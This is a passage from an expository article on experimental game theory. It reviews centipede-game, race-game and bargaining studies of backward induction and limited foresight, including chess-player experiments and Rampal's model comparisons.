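Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang later had players of a twelve-move game choose in advance when to take. The plans listed in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) imply that about 62% of those games would end at moves 7 to 9, with four to six moves still to play. These players stopped further from the end when the game was longer, whereas players who looked a fixed number of moves ahead would stop at about the same distance from the end in every game.

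Stakes may explain part of the difference between the four-move and six-move games. With three moves left, players chose to take 53% of the time in the six-move game, where the pot was four times as large, and 38% of the time in the four-move game. According to EconPort, 15% of games ended on the first move in a four-move version with higher stakes, compared with 7% in the ordinary version.

### Other reasons to pass

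A player who saw the whole game could also have had good reason to pass. At move 5, player 1 earns more on average by passing if player 2 passes at move 6 more than one time in seven. Player 2 did so in 4 of the 26 games that got that far, which is slightly more than one in seven. Passing also earned more on average at every earlier move, so a player who knew how others behaved would have passed until move 6. Players who took at move 3 or 4 earned less on average than they would have by passing.

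McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players believe there is a small chance of meeting an altruist, who passes to make the pot grow. A selfish player then gains by passing early, because an altruist will pass the pot back. Even a selfish opponent may pass it back if they mistake the player for an altruist.

With Mark Fey, they tested this idea in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, where passing never increases the total. The two pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of one pot into the other, making them less equal. For example, if each pot starts with 100, they hold 75 and 125 after one pass, and about 56 and 144 after two. Taking at once splits the money equally, so neither generosity nor fairness gives player 1 a reason to pass. Yet Engineering & Science reports that more than half of the games continued past the first move, although all of them ended early.

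In 2025, Hu and colleagues found that their games ended on average between moves 4.6 and 5.4 when the pot grew and between moves 1.2 and 1.9 when it didn't. A growing pot also gives selfish players more to gain from passing, so the difference doesn't reflect generosity alone.

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey turned to quantal response, which attributes passing to mistakes instead of altruists. It can explain passing in both kinds of game, but the simplest version, as fitted by McKelvey and Palfrey, matches the six-move data poorly at the first and last moves. It predicts that players take at move 1 in 24% of games, but they did so in fewer than 1%. It also predicts that only 2% of players who reach move 6 will pass there, but 15% did.

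The best-fitting value of λ, which measures how closely players follow payoffs, also changes with the length of the game, from 1.70 for four moves to 0.61 for six. Mistakes whose probability depends only on the payoff lost are therefore not enough to explain the results.

### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to reasoning backward, so if people pass in the centipede game because they lack this skill, chess players should stop the game early. *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reports a field experiment in which 69% of the highly ranked chess players who moved first stopped the game immediately, including all 26 Grandmasters.

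They also ran a laboratory experiment with chess players and students. Students' games ended at the first move about ten times as often against a chess player as against another student. Facing a stronger opponent doesn't make a student better at backward induction, so this difference must come from what players expect of each other.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment at two American tournaments and found almost the opposite. They recruited 206 chess players, including 26 Grandmasters. The payoffs were ten times those in McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game, so player 1 could take $4 at once or end up with $256 if both always passed.

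Only 4 of the 102 games ended at move 1, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there. Games most often ended at move 5 (26%) or move 4 (25%), much as in the students' first round. Passing at the first move earned player 1 an average of $44.85. Seven of the 19 players who reached the last move passed, which cost them $64 each. Limited foresight can't explain that choice, because a player at the last move sees both payoffs directly.

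Nobody has shown why the two experiments differ so much. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's subjects knew they were facing other chess players. At the American tournaments, players could probably guess this, but the experimenters didn't tell them. Levitt and colleagues also point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw or to share prize money before a game. One Grandmaster explained his decision to continue by saying of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him."

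### Games in which trust doesn't matter

Levitt and colleagues had the same chess players play a race game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever reaches 100 wins $10, and the other gets nothing. A player who brings the total to 90 can guarantee a win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning applies to 80, 70 and so on, so the second player can always win by moving to 10 and then to each later multiple of ten.

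This strategy wins whatever the opponent does, so a player who knows it doesn't need to consider how well the opponent reasons. Only one player gets a prize, so cooperation can't make both better off. A race game therefore tests a player's own reasoning much more directly than a centipede game does.

In 57% of the pairs, a player moved to 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. In a second version, players could add any number from 1 to 10, which makes the key totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 13% of pairs solved this version from the first move. Players probably did better in the first version because multiples of ten are easier to notice. The number of steps of backward reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because it is the same in both versions.

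Later moves in the second version are better evidence of lookahead. To see that 89 wins, a player must look three moves ahead (their own move, the opponent's reply and their own winning move). Of the players who had a chance to move to 89 before anyone had solved the game, 75% did so. Seeing that 78 wins requires looking five moves ahead, and only 20% of players with a similar chance moved there. These figures leave out pairs who had already solved the game, so they understate how far ahead the whole group could look.

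Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race game. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at move 1. The fifteen stopped at only 17% of their opportunities. Players who solved neither race before its final stage also passed very often. Levitt and colleagues therefore doubt that centipede games measure backward induction. The best race players, at least, passed for some reason other than an inability to reason backward.

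People also do better with practice. Among pairs who played the easier race first, 29% solved the harder one by the time the total reached 12, compared with 14% of those who played the harder one first. *Experience and insight in the race game* (2010) also reports that people learn to analyse such games from the end and can apply this to a related game.

### Betting on an opponent's mistakes

To test whether players doubt their opponents' foresight, researchers need a different design, in which the game rewards players for judging an opponent correctly without giving them a reason to be generous. *A Note on Disbelief in Others regarding Backward Induction* (2017) used a modified race game to separate players' own ability from their doubts about others. It found that players behaved differently when their results depended on others who might fail.

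Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, gave players a way to bet on an opponent's mistakes. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the opponent has just removed.

Before the game, each player says whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose choice counts. The winner gets 500 points if they went first but only 200 if they went second, and the loser gets 50. Going first is therefore a bet that the opponent will make a mistake, and it raises a player's expected payoff if the chance of a mistake is more than one in three.

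The first experiment had 154 participants at Ohio State University. Of these, 74 practised the game for twelve rounds, during which the share who chose to go first fell from 78% to 3%. The other 80 did something unrelated. Both groups then played eight rounds together, and everyone knew whether their opponent had practised.

When the trained players met newcomers, they chose to go first significantly more often than when they met each other. In the first two mixed rounds, trained players who faced newcomers averaged 216 points when they went first and 194 when they went second. In later rounds, the newcomers had improved and going second earned more points. Trained players won all 15 games in which an opponent's mistake gave them the chance, so generosity doesn't explain their choice to go first.

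The second experiment had 102 participants and used thirteen items. In each round, everyone first played a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes. Trained players then saw how their next opponent had done against the computer, but not whether that opponent had practised. They were more likely to go first against someone who had lost to the computer. Players can therefore judge an opponent's foresight from earlier play and act on it.

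### Fitting depth to the mistakes

The timing of mistakes is further evidence of short lookahead. In Rampal's first experiment, players with a winning position made a mistake 8% to 12% of the time when six to eight items were left, but less than 2% when two to four were left. Players who can look only a few moves ahead would make mistakes in this pattern.

Random error could produce some of the same pattern, because an early mistake reduces a player's expected payoff less if the opponent may also make one later. Rampal therefore compared limited foresight equilibrium, Rampal's own model, with a level-k model and quantal response. The table shows the log-likelihood of the data under each model. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

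| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | −924 | −944 |
| Level-k | −947 | −1,112 |
| Quantal response | −949 | −1,489 |

In the first experiment, the limited foresight model did only slightly better than the quantal response model, and the difference was barely significant. The gap was much larger in the second experiment, but the quantal response model could not incorporate the opponent's result against the computer.

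The level-k model had no level-0 players, so it treated every mistake as an unexplained error. Mistakes affected 13% of the observations in the first experiment and 57% in the second. Adding level-0 players improved the model's fit in the first experiment to −941, but it still fit significantly worse than the limited foresight model. Level-0 players are equally likely to make mistakes at every stage, whereas real players made fewer near the end.

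Rampal's model allows only three levels of foresight. In the second experiment, the best fit assigned full foresight to 50% of players. Another 38% could play perfectly once they knew who went first, but didn't see in advance that going second was better. The remaining 12% could see only their current move. These shares include both newcomers and trained players, most of whom had learned the winning strategy. Among newcomers who played each other in the first experiment, the model assigned full foresight to only 23% and the shortest foresight to 30%.

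None of the three models explains why players in a losing position usually removed one item, even when five were left. With more items left, removing one might keep the opponent from foreseeing the end of the game. With five left, all of Rampal's player types can play perfectly from then on, so removing one makes no difference.

Mantovani's *Limited backward induction* tested short lookahead with a modified Game of 21, another race game. Most players reasoned strategically about nearby positions instead of working backward from the end of the game.

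All these experiments infer lookahead from players' choices. In 2002, Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon instead recorded what information people looked at while bargaining over three rounds. A player who never looks at the amount available in the third round can't be reasoning backward from it, however generous or trusting they are. Looking at the amount doesn't prove that a player is reasoning backward, because they may not use it. Levitt and colleagues report that limited reasoning and social preferences both affected behaviour in the experiment.

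Short lookahead also seems to matter when people play for large prizes. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; journal version March 2026) examines more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In one game on the show, three contestants take turns spinning a wheel once or twice, and whoever comes closest to a dollar without going over wins. Each contestant sees the earlier results, so backward induction gives the best strategy. Contestants systematically departed from it, and a quantal response model with limited foresight explained their choices well. That model includes both short lookahead and random error, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.
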